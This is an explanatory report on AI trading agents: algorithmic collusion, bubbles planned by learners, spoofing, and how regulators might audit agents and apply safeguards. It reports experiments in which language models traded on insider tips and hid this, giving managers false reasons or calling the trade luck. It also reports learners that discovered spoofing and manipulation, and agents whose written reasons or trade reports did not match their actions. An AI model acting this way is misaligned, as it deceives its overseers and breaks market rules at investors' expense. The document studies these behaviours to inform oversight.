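Whether the bias should be called "collusion" is debatable. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counted 322 uses of variants of the word in the 44-page paper by Dou and colleagues, and objected that collusion means a secret agreement, which the paper rules out. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results: the traders earn more than competitors would, and each could gain temporarily by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection has some force for the noisy market, where two learners make the same mistake and happen to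 benefit, but less for the quiet market, where each learner's restraint depends on what the other did last time.

### Who pays for the extra profit?

The learners' profits came from different people in different markets. In the units of the simulation:

| Market | Profit of each learner | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Many investors who ignore news, little noise | 54 | Those investors lost 108 |
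| Many investors who ignore news, much noise | 54 | Those investors lost 88, noise traders 20 |
| Many investors who ignore news, extreme noise | 54.5 | Noise traders lost 125, the investors gained 16 |
| Few investors who ignore news | 0.54 | Noise traders lost 1.08 |

These are total profits, and the learners would have earned most of them even if they had competed. The last market offers much less profit because its market maker focuses on matching the price to the asset's true value.

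Collusion also makes prices less informative for other traders. In the $112 example, competition takes the price to $108, which is $4 too low. Two learners buying 3,500 shares each take it only to $107, which raises their profit by 9% and the pricing error by 25%. In the simulations, more collusion went with less accurate prices and lower liquidity, whether the collusion came from punishment or bias. The effect shrank as the number of informed learners rose from two to nine, although in the quiet market the decline began only from four.

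### Bubbles that learners plan together

Ordinary Q-learning only reacts to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's next paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gave the learners a planning module that lets them anticipate how today's orders will change tomorrow's market. In the paper's market, a few informed speculators trade alongside trend followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who would correct a wrong price but are short of money.

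Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy together and push the price past $105. Trend followers buy because the price is rising, which pushes it to $112. The speculators then sell to them, the price falls back to $105, and the trend followers lose money. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

Human speculators would find this hard to sustain without an agreement. Once the bubble is large, each would rather sell before the others, and if one defects so early that no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing the defection. When trend following was strong, the planning learners overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating.

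In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein compares the planning learners with ordinary Q-learners, which did not produce this pattern in the same market. He considers the planning result more worrying for regulators than the earlier one because it threatens the market's stability as well as its fairness. His slides for a 2026 European Central Bank conference describe the final sale as a "crash-like reversal" (Goldstein, 2026).

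The scheme needs trend followers, and language-model agents could supply them. Some of the models in Saxena and colleagues' forecasting experiment followed prices into bubbles, and Gemini 3 Flash profited from them. Learners that can plan would probably find it profitable to trade against such agents. This would be a danger even if every language-model agent followed its instructions.

### Misleading orders and a distorted benchmark

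Collusion needs at least two learners, but one is enough for some kinds of manipulation, such as spoofing. A trader spoofs by placing orders it intends to cancel, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. Spoofing is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) wrote a spoofing program for a simulated market and trained a second program to recognise its pattern of orders. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a learner rewarded only for profit, which arrived at spoofing as its best strategy. When Byrd changed the reward to penalise sequences of orders resembling spoofing, the learner stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one than spoofing would have earned.

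The remedy worked because Byrd had examples of spoofing to train the recogniser on, which a supervisor would not have for a strategy nobody has seen before. The cautious trading of Dou and colleagues' learners would also be hard to penalise this way, since a small order on good news looks ordinary.

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a trader with a different incentive. A benchmark is a reference price that other contracts use to settle payments. If a firm calculates it from actual trades, anyone who holds such contracts may gain by trading at a loss to move it. In a simulated market, the researchers gave one trader outside holdings tied to the benchmark and let it learn how to trade. It earned less in the market but much more on its outside holdings.

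The researchers built the incentive into this experiment, so its result is less surprising than spoofing by a learner with no outside interests would be. But it shows why a supervisor needs to know what else an agent's owner holds, because the trades alone would look like those of a trader doing badly.

### Language models with a tempting tip

A language-model agent can find a forbidden strategy without making millions of losing trades, because its training text already describes most such strategies. In the best-known test, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio (*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, 2023). The firm was doing badly and management wanted better results. The model then received a tip about an unannounced merger. It knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but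 it often bought the shares anyway and gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but later tests found related behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used the same scenario with Meta's open model Llama 3.3, which also made insider trades and concealed them. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy asked nine models to play the head of a financial company that could use its customers' money to pay its debts. The models differed widely in how likely they were to do so. Higher expected profits made misuse more likely and regulation made it less likely, as economists would predict for people.

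These tests show that some models will break a rule they know when there is enough to gain. They are weaker evidence about whether models would discover such opportunities by themselves, because the researchers gave them the opportunity. Each test covers particular models in an artificial scenario, so a firm would have to repeat it on the model it plans to use, with its own instructions.

### Long training in a market that stands still

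The Q-learners needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. In a market with one trade a second for six and a half hours a day, this would take from more than three years to more than 8,000 years. At one trade a millisecond, it would take from less than a day to eight and a half years. The number of rivals, the way they learn and the behaviour of the asset would all have to stay the same throughout, which rarely happens for long in real markets.

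Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't train such programs in live markets. Hedge funds often train them in simulations first, as carmakers do with self-driving cars, and a simulation can run through billions of periods in hours. This answers the objection about time, but each firm trains its program separately. Two learners that developed triggers in separate simulations may not recognise each other's signals when they meet in the market.

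In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took algorithms that had learned to collude when setting the prices of goods and moved them into a market with unfamiliar opponents. The collusion consistently broke down. It survived when the researchers restricted the available strategies, which stopped the algorithms from adapting too closely to their training partners. Collusion through a trigger therefore looks unlikely between firms that train independently and never retrain, unless their designs happen to be similar. Collusion through the learning bias doesn't have this weakness, because each learner can acquire the bias alone.

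Language models weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language-model agents set prices for competing products and soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how much more they charged. The agents had already been trained on text, so they did not need billions of rounds of practice. However, each seller set its price directly, and such prices are easier to coordinate than orders in a securities market.

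### Rivals and supervisors who adapt

Two learners can profit from holding back only if nobody else takes the trades they leave. A third firm that knows the asset is worth $112 can buy at $107 and collect part of the profit. Collusion did weaken in the simulations when more informed learners took part, but no simulation had more than nine of them. Specialised markets may have only a handful of well-informed firms, while a heavily traded share has many more.

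A firm could also break up the arrangement by using a better algorithm. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) let each learner choose how sophisticated its learning should be. The learners sometimes settled on cruder methods together, although any one of them could have earned more by upgrading if the others did not. Upgrading would have led the others to upgrade too, until none of them earned much. Better technology might therefore not restore competition, but this assumes that no new firm arrives with a better algorithm.

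The simulated market maker adapts by regularly using the last 10,000 periods to re-estimate how to set prices, and the results held when it was itself a Q-learner. But the simulations have no supervisor. A real supervisor could investigate odd patterns, fine the program's owner or change the rules, and the owner could switch the program off.

No regulator has publicly confirmed a case of learners colluding in a live securities market. According to the 2024 version of Dou and colleagues' paper, Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, said there was evidence that machines in high-frequency trading had begun to cooperate without human involvement, but his remark doesn't establish a case. The absence of confirmed cases isn't strong evidence of safety because, as Goldstein points out, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. He told Fair Observer that the machines "come to behave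 in a way that is difficult to detect". There may also be little collusion to find, since the Dutch regulator studied four trading firms and found none using reinforcement learning. The best-known exception is a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning and has SEC approval.

### Do laboratory results carry over?

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms are more reliable guides to the real world than experiments on people. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in the real world, but algorithms "do not know the difference between the two", so he considers the results quite credible for real markets.

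He is right about awareness for Q-learners, because a table of values has no entry for being watched. But laboratory results can also fail because the laboratory differs from the market, and this matters more for a learner than for a fixed rule because the learner develops its strategy in response to its surroundings. In Dou and colleagues' own experiments, the same code used punishment in a quiet market but not in a noisy one, and it lost its extra profits when the researchers hid one number from it.

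For language models, even the point about awareness is doubtful. Gemini 3 Flash could name the 2008 experiment that Saxena and colleagues were repeating. A model that can recognise a well-known test may behave differently in it, perhaps better, than it would with a customer's money.

Findings about Q-learners may not apply to language-model agents at all. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested both as investors in a simulated mutual fund, where they had to decide whether to withdraw their money. The Q-learners coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. The language-model agents understood the structure of the problem but held different beliefs, so they coordinated less and were harder to predict. Trigger strategies found in Q-learners are therefore weak evidence about language-model agents on Robinhood.

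### Evidence from German petrol stations

The closest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what they charged and what the fuel cost them. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes.

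Margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby, but not at stations with a local monopoly. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition, since a local monopoly faces none. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Margins began to rise about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other.

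The study is the best evidence that such effects occur outside simulations, but it can't show what the software was doing. Stations may have bought it from the same supplier, so the restraint could have come from the product's design rather than from learning. In the 2024 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues compare this arrangement to a hub and spokes, with the common supplier at the centre, and suggest that speculators who build on similar foundation models could end up in the same position.

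Petrol is also easier to collude on than shares. Each station posts a price that its rivals can check at any time, so a price cut is obvious, much as an oversized order is in Dou and colleagues' quiet market. In a securities market, thousands of traders contribute to one price, so a rival's order is much harder to pick out. The petrol result supports the punishment mechanism in a small, transparent market, but offers little support for the learning bias in a noisy one.

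### Could a learner come to profit from stress?

So far the strategies have harmed competitors and customers, but central bankers also worry about agents that gain from a crisis. In an April 2025 report, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote that "models might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" (quoted in Gizmodo) and might then act to make such events more likely.

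The Q-learning formula shows how this could happen without any intention to cause a crisis. The update adds the value of the next state to the profit from the current trade, so an action gets credit for leading to a profitable state. Suppose a calm market is worth 100 to a learner and a stressed one 300, perhaps because buying and selling prices are then further apart. Let *ρ* be 0.95. If the learner holds its shares, the chance of stress in the next period is 1%, and holding is worth

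0.95 × (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 300) = 96.9.

If it sells heavily, it loses 5 on the trade but raises the chance of stress to 5%:

−5 + 0.95 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 300) = 99.5.

Selling comes out ahead, so the learner sells. An owner who looked at each trade separately would see a series of small losses.

This outcome requires an agent large enough to change the odds of a crisis, and few traders are that large. The agent must also have experienced enough crises to learn how profitable they can be, and real crises are rare. Training in simulated markets may remove the second obstacle. If a firm runs its learner through thousands of artificial crashes to teach it caution, the learner could also learn that crashes are profitable.

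Not every trader profits from a crisis. Khandani and Lo simulated an intermediary that bought falling shares, and it lost heavily in August 2007. A learner that traded the same way would learn to value stressed markets less than calm ones, and the formula would steer it away from actions that cause stress. A learner that sold short ahead of forced sellers, as some traders did in 1987, would learn to value stressed markets more, and the formula would steer it toward those actions.

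In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued that trading agents built on deep neural networks might learn to amplify shocks because it is profitable. He wanted firms to train such agents extensively, test them in simulated markets with many other agents, and hold them to tight limits on losses. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

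Neither Hall nor the committee has pointed to an agent that has done this. The closest demonstration is the planning experiment, in which learners profited from instability they had created. It involved bubbles in a single asset, with trend followers to exploit, and setting off a crisis across a whole market would take much more. Based on the simulation, a supervisor could look for an agent that regularly loses a little in calm markets and earns most of its money in turbulent ones that its own orders helped to create.

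## Can anyone establish why an agent traded?

An agent that loses a little in calm markets and profits from turbulence it helped to create may have learned to cause turbulence, or it may have been lucky. To tell which, a supervisor would have to establish why it traded, which in practice means working out what it would have done under different conditions. For example, if trading volume explains an order, a different volume would have produced a different order.

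Anyone can work out on paper why a written rule led to a trade. For example, the 9% rule of 2010 would have called for half the sales at half the trading volume. Readable code also let investigators find the fault at Knight Capital.

Even so, regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the 2010 crash, and people still argue about its cause. The argument is mostly about the market, since nobody disputes the program's 9% instruction. Investigators couldn't rerun everyone else's trading to see what would have happened if the program had sold more slowly or not at all. They would face the same difficulty with newer agents, and they would also have no reliable way to tell, from an agent's workings or its own account, why it acted.

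### A table of values and its history

A Q-learner's table is easy to read, but it doesn't show where its values came from. In the earlier example, the table wouldn't show that the −15 for a large order came from a single unlucky trade. To find that out, an investigator needs the training history, which may cover billions of periods. A learner built on a neural network has no readable table. It stores what it has learned in many weights, each of which affects many decisions.

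An investigator can still rerun a learner if the firm saved a copy from the day of the trade. With exploration switched off, the same inputs always give the same order, so the investigator can change one input at a time to see which ones affect it. Dou and colleagues found their learners' price trigger this way. A firm whose agent learns after every trade would have to save a copy after every trade.

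### Rerunning a language model

Language models often fail this first step, because the same inputs can produce different orders. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied simulated markets mid-run and gave both copies the same random numbers. They first checked that untouched copies behaved alike. The copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls when the models ran on the researchers' own computers, but in 23% to 45% of calls to OpenAI models over the internet, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it can repeat an answer on request.

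Turning down a model's randomness doesn't ensure that its trades can be reproduced. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but the models still produced different sequences of trades on identical market data. Providers also retire old models, and a firm that rented one can then no longer rerun it. A firm can avoid this by using a model with public weights and keeping its own copy.

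Investigators can still learn something from a model whose answers vary if they have the version the agent used. Suppose they replay the agent's decision 100 times with the headline it saw, and it sells 90 times. In 100 replays without the headline, it sells 5 times. At least 85 of the 90 sales, or 94%, therefore depended on the headline, but the investigators still can't be certain that the real sale did.

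Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model write a trading strategy as code, which ordinary software then runs. The trades become as repeatable as those of the 9% rule, and anyone with the code can read it, though they can't tell from it why the model wrote it that way. The programs are also less flexible than an agent. Those in the benchmark work from prices and volumes, so they can't respond to a news story.

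### One name changed in a hoax

Wang and Saxena replayed hoaxes including the false 2013 Associated Press tweet saying that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. When they showed the original wording to Gemini 3.5 Flash, it sold its shares in 28% of 162 decisions. It named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax in 98 of the 116 replies in which it didn't sell. An owner reading those replies could reasonably conclude that the agent questions alarming news before acting on it.

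The main test replaced Obama's name with "the President" and was otherwise the same. Gemini sold in 96% of decisions there, and by the same arithmetic as before, at least 71% of those sales depended on the name being absent. When the name was included, Gemini had apparently recognised a famous event instead of judging whether the claim was plausible.

The replies weren't exactly false, and the ones that named the hack made clear where the knowledge came from. But they would mislead anyone who used them to predict how the agent would treat a new hoax, which is what a manipulator would write.

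A model may also use what it remembers without any sign of this in its written reasoning. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which models had to act as if they didn't know outcomes they had already learned. Models trained to reason at length showed the least sign of the forbidden knowledge in their reasoning, but the largest gap between pretended and real ignorance.

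### Do the stated reasons drive the trades?

Most language-model agents write down their reasons, which *TradingAgents* presents as a major advantage over earlier learning programs. The written reasons explain a trade only if the order matches the stated decision and the decision follows from those reasons.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tampered with one part of a trading agent at a time and replayed a month of American share prices. An agent that chose its own tools gained 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with fake news. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, gained 5.8% with the fake news and never put more than 19% of its money in one share, while the first put in up to 77%. These results compare returns and holdings, not explanations, although the paper's subtitle is about whether such agents are "faithful". Part of the first agent's 6-point gap between real and fake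 news may also be chance, since repeat runs of one model differed by almost as much in Wang's longer share replays.

Later studies of agents' explanations suggest a strong link between the decision an agent states and the order it places. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that agents in simulated markets were significantly more likely to buy after writing that they intended to. In a poker experiment in Yufeng Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents labeled their decision before acting, and their action differed from the label in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model.

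The link from reasons to decision was weaker. Poker suits this test because a simple rule connects a player's chance of winning to the right move. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. It restated the rule to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 5 points. It then matched the other player's bet instead of raising, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

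Haiku contradicted its own rule like this in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and all but one of those errors were too cautious. When Yufeng Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, the error rate halved. A trading agent with this habit could write a sound case for buying and then decline to buy, out of caution its analysis doesn't support.

Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, found a similar gap in trading. They scored coherence by combining a separate language model's judgement of whether each portfolio followed from the agent's written analysis with a mechanical comparison of signals and trades. In a year-long replay and four weeks of practice trading through a live broker, the portfolios systematically failed to follow the analysis. Claude Haiku 4.5, working as a committee of roles, had the best risk-adjusted return of the set-ups that ran reliably. Its coherence score was the lowest, at 0.23 against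 0.33 to 0.47 for the other nine set-ups, so good returns do not show that an agent's explanations are accurate.

The most direct evidence comes from changing a model's internal values. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave five open models equal amounts of good and bad news about 427 companies and made them choose between buying and selling. Qwen3-8B chose to buy about 79% of the time. The researchers then shifted the value of one neuron, one of the many numbers the model computes before it answers, until the model bought and sold equally often. This changed 30% of its decisions. Given the same evidence as before about JPMorgan and Nvidia, the model switched from buying to selling, and its written reasons now stressed the risks.

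When Qwen did its own research, a similar shift in the neuron raised the share of its searches that looked for bad news by 88%. An auditor would find pessimistic searches, pessimistic evidence and a decision to sell, all consistent with one another, and no sign that the neuron had been adjusted. Nobody adjusts neurons in an ordinary trading agent, but the unaltered model already leaned towards buying when the evidence was balanced. Two of the five models had no such leaning, and a real agent could also choose to hold, which the experiment didn't allow.

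Investigators can look for a tendency in a language model's advice without relying on its own explanations. *One Size Fits None* used statistical models to predict the recommended portfolios from clients' details. Clients' reported risk tolerance mattered far more than their age or how long they planned to invest. This method shows what drives an agent's advice on average, if the statistical model predicts that advice well, but it can't explain an individual trade.

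### What full records can prove

Defenders of trading agents can fairly reply that people's reasons for trading are also hard to establish. A fund manager who sold in August 2007 may have left a few emails and a memory influenced by later events, whereas an agent can leave a record of the exact text it received, its reply and the order it placed, with the time of each.

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such records reveal. Thirteen models each managed a simulated account of a million yuan, choosing among ten Chinese shares three times a day from March to June 2026. The researchers saved the agents' reports, their orders, the responses to those orders, and the accounts before and after. They examined 1,070 decision points at which agents had traded.

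At 25% of its trading points, Qwen3 235B's description of its trades didn't match what had happened in the account. Records can settle whether such a description is accurate. Across all models, the case for a trade misused evidence, left out an important fact or couldn't be verified at 67% of the points. For example, a report might cite rising revenue as a reason to buy and ignore heavy losses in the same document. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.8%, but had at least one gap of some kind at 68% of its trading points.

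Two people with finance backgrounds judged the evidence separately and agreed in about 96% of cases, so the gaps weren't just one reader's opinion. The study didn't compare the agents with human traders, whose notes might have been just as poor.

These records show what an agent could have seen, what it wrote and what it did. They don't establish that the cited evidence caused the trade, because an agent can cite the right document and buy for another reason. Xia and colleagues say that explanations need structured decision logs to be faithful. Checking an explanation does require logs, but it also requires changing the evidence and running the same model again.

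The records can also be incomplete. Qu and Chen note that providers generally don't return a model's private reasoning, so the researchers could save only its length. In the auction experiment by Struski and colleagues, reasoning was available for only one model, and the researchers treated it as suggestive rather than direct evidence of how the model decided.

Firms could also alter their logs after a loss. In Qu and Chen's system, each entry carries a code computed from the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every code, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest code.

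### Who ran which algorithm?

Even a complete explanation of why one agent traded would not explain a fall in the whole market. Trading records like those Kirilenko and colleagues used to study the 2010 flash crash might show that 3,000 accounts sold the same stock within four minutes, but not that 2,400 of those accounts ran the same model. A regulator would need to know that to tell a fault in one model from a general reaction to bad news.

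Researchers can't make that link either, which is one reason Goldstein and his co-authors study simulations. Brokers have some of the missing information. Robinhood knows which model a customer has picked for an agent inside its app, but it may not know which model runs an agent that the customer connects from outside.

### Proof of intent

Collusion cases have rested on evidence of communication or intent, Goldstein notes, and learners that coordinate through prices alone leave no such evidence. Manipulation cases often depend on intent too. In 2015, Michael Coscia stood trial in the first American criminal prosecution for spoofing. His software placed large futures orders and quickly cancelled them, and its programmer testified that he had built it to keep those orders from trading. If a learner discovers spoofing by itself when its owner asked only for profit, no programmer could give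 such testimony.

Language models sometimes write what looks like a confession. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes a small Llama model that traded on an inside tip. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that the report should leave out the tip "to maintain plausible deniability". It later told its manager that the trade had been lucky.

It is doubtful that such text proves the model had an intention of its own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this objection to the GPT-4 insider-trading experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which the researchers supplied both the role and the goal. Changing the instructions greatly changed how often GPT-4 used the tip. In a real case, investigators would therefore have to examine what the owner and the developer wrote as well as the model's reasoning.

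Threats in an agent's notes are also weak evidence. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and open models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. An investigator searching the text for threats would have suspected models that never retaliated.

Tran and Yu propose testing how agents respond when a rival undercuts them. If two sellers both charge 1.81, for example, the researchers copy the market, make one seller in the copy charge 1.63, and see whether the other cuts its price too. They tried this on pairs of small models trained by trial and error. Two of the pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In one pair, neither seller reacted to a 10% cut, so cutting was profitable. In the other, the rival matched the cut in full and the seller that made it lost money. Only the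 second pair was enforcing high prices, which an observer couldn't have learned from prices and profits alone.

Enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs of that kind. The test also exposed a weakness in using market data alone. Earlier researchers had treated a seller's tendency to follow its rival's last price as a sign of punishment, but a model told to care only about its current profit did the same.

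The method avoids the question of intent, but it requires a copy of the agent and its market. For a deployed agent that nobody can copy, Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of its market or comparing similar markets, which would give less precise results. Using a replica would need the owner's cooperation. As long as cases depend on communication or intent, a regulator could show that two agents punish each other for competing and still lack the proof it needs.

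## Do safeguards designed for fixed rules work on agents?

Most of the safeguards that followed past crashes act on orders and prices, so they work without anyone knowing why a trader placed an order. A broker's software can reject an order for a million shares from a customer who can afford a hundred. An exchange can pause trading in a share that has dropped too fast, whether the seller is a pension fund, a fixed rule or a language model. This is useful for agents, whose reasons for trading are hard to establish. The difficulty is choosing which orders and price moves should trigger the safeguards.

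### Checks on orders and pauses in trading

Some American brokers used to let customers send orders to the exchanges under the broker's name without checking them. The SEC ended this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Brokers must now run automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. If a customer has a $10,000 limit and has already used $9,000 of it, an order to buy $2,000 of shares is rejected.

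Such a limit works only if it can stop a trading order. According to the SEC's order against Knight Capital, the firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up in 2012, but had never linked that limit to automatic controls.

RTS 6, the EU's regulation on algorithmic trading, has more detailed requirements. An investment firm's software must:

- reject orders priced too far from the current market;
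- cap the value and the number of shares in each order;
- cap the number of messages a program can send to an exchange;
- disable a program that has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on.

The firm also needs a kill switch that can cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and staff who watch the trading live. The repetition limit would have suited the failure at Knight, whose router kept filling orders it had already completed.

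American exchanges introduced circuit breakers for the whole market after the 1987 crash. Under the present version, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%, except in the last 35 minutes of trading. At 20% the market closes for the day. These breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. The version in force during the flash crash of May 2010 started at a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow's fall stopped just short of that.

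Regulators introduced Limit Up-Limit Down in response to the flash crash to pause trading in individual shares. Exchanges block trades in a large company's shares at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Smaller companies' shares have wider bands.

### The safeguards in the simulated crashes

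Wang and Saxena added an exchange pause of this kind to the simulated market in which their agents caused and deepened crashes. They also tried three controls that work outside the language model:

- An order freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. The trigger is a fall within 60 seconds of more than three standard deviations, meaning three times the typical move in a calm minute.
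- Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost more than 3% of a full position, or about $900.
- A second-source rule lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 agents that trade as DeepSeek did.

| Controls | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
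|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second source | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze, hard limits and second source | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

Results after the headline were nearly identical for the other two models, which needed less restraining in the other two shocks.

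The freeze works because it starts early. The simulated price moves randomly by about a cent a second, so three standard deviations over a minute come to roughly 15 to 25 cents. One agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. After the headline, more than one agent sells every second, so the freeze probably starts within seconds of the first sales.

Hard limits act later. Nothing stops the agents until the price is about $97, when all those that still hold their shares hit the 3% limit together, which explains why the average fall is a little above 3%. In 6% of headline runs, the price still falls far enough to count as a flash crash.

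The second-source rule completely removes the false headline's effect but does nothing about agents that sell because the price is falling. It also has to work for nearly all agents, since the headline crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs when a quarter of 800 agents missed the check. Real hoaxes might pass such a check anyway, because they have reached the public through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service that looked genuine. A second outlet may also copy the first.

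The freeze and hard limits still kept the outside crash to 9.2% when the agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240. A firm therefore doesn't need a faster model to react to a crash, as long as ordinary software can stop the orders.

### A pause that never started

The exchange pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents, or in any of 1,500 runs with the real hoaxes. Wang and Saxena explain that the agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the five-minute average falls along with the price.

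Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The last five minutes then consist of one minute at $100 and four minutes averaging $96, so the average is

(1 × $100 + 4 × $96) / 5 = $96.80.

The lower edge of the band is 5% below the average price of $96.80, at $91.96, and the price hasn't reached it. A 5% limit measured from the starting price of $100 would have been at $95, which the price passed after two and a half minutes. If the whole fall had taken one minute, the average at the end of that minute would still be $99.20 and the lower edge about $94.24, so the price would have hit the edge before the minute was over.

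The real band moves slightly less smoothly than the simulated one, because exchanges move it only when the average has changed by at least 1%. A real band could therefore lag behind and catch some of these borderline falls. The basic weakness would remain, because the pause is designed for sudden falls, and agents that take turns selling can produce a large fall without a sudden one.

The pause did better in the outside crash, where trading stopped about twice per run. The fall was 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with agents and no pause, and 12.9% with both, so the pause removed roughly half of the fall that the agents added.

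A market-wide circuit breaker would not have helped in the headline crash, because only one company's share fell, and even a large company makes up only a few percent of the index.

### Stop trading or start selling?

Many investors would see a stop-loss order, which sells the position, as the obvious way to limit a loss. Wang and Saxena's hard limit instead leaves the agent holding its shares and unable to trade.

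The 450 runs with stop-losses used the same 3% threshold and covered the three models and the three shocks. In 400 of these runs, the price fell by more than half, because each round of sales pushed more accounts past their thresholds. The 400 agents own 120,000 shares. Even at the price impact of a calm market, selling all the shares at once lowers the price by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48. In the cascade formula, *g* is far above 1.

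The order freeze didn't help, because stop-loss sales are automatic and bypassed it. With both in place, the outside crash became a collapse in 150 of 150 runs. The exchange pause was designed for collapses this sudden, so the damage in a real market would probably be smaller. The direction of the result is still credible, because stop-loss orders also made things worse for individual shares in May 2010.

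A stop-loss that makes sense for one investor can be dangerous for investors as a group. Brokers offer it as protection, and customers can easily write one into an agent's instructions. A limit that only stops the agent leaves the investor exposed to further losses if the news is true. In Wang and Saxena's test with true news, agents without controls sold below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 points behind someone who held the shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

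That comparison favors the halt, though, because the simulated value traders know the new value and bring the price there quickly. A real company can lose value over weeks as more bad news comes out, and an investor whose agent stopped at the first 3% loss would have to notice and decide what to do.

### What a freeze costs

A freeze this sensitive also starts when nothing is wrong. Wang and Saxena measured how often it happened in an hour without any shock, when the agents' own trades sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the cost is easy to work out:

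| Agents | Trigger | False freezes per hour | Time frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 DeepSeek | 3 standard deviations | 0.6 | 6 minutes |
| 400 DeepSeek | 5 standard deviations | 0.2 | 2 minutes |
| 400 Gemini | 3 standard deviations | 2.4 | 24 minutes |
| 400 Gemini | 5 standard deviations | 1.5 | 15 minutes |

The safeguards reduced Gemini agents' normal trading more because these agents often buy after small falls. With the freeze and the hard limits, their trading in a calm hour dropped from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. The 300-share cap largely caused this drop, since the agents started with 300 shares and couldn't buy more. Doubling the cap restored their normal trading and barely weakened the protection. The looser trigger was also worthwhile, as the freeze and hard limits together still kept every shock within 1.5 points of its depth without agents.

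The trigger would be harder to set in real markets. In the simulation, the noise is constant throughout the hour, so three standard deviations is always the same size of price move. Real prices vary much more at the opening and after company announcements, so a trigger calibrated at lunchtime would freeze agents every morning.

The simulation also leaves out a larger harm. The value traders, whose purchases end every crash, aren't agents and never freeze. If some of them were agents under the same rule, a freeze would remove buyers when they were needed to end the crash. Halving the number of value traders doubled the outside crash, and freezing half of them would presumably do similar harm. The paper also recommends that agents cancel non-essential waiting orders during a shock, which protects the agents' owners but could empty the order book, as happened in 2010.

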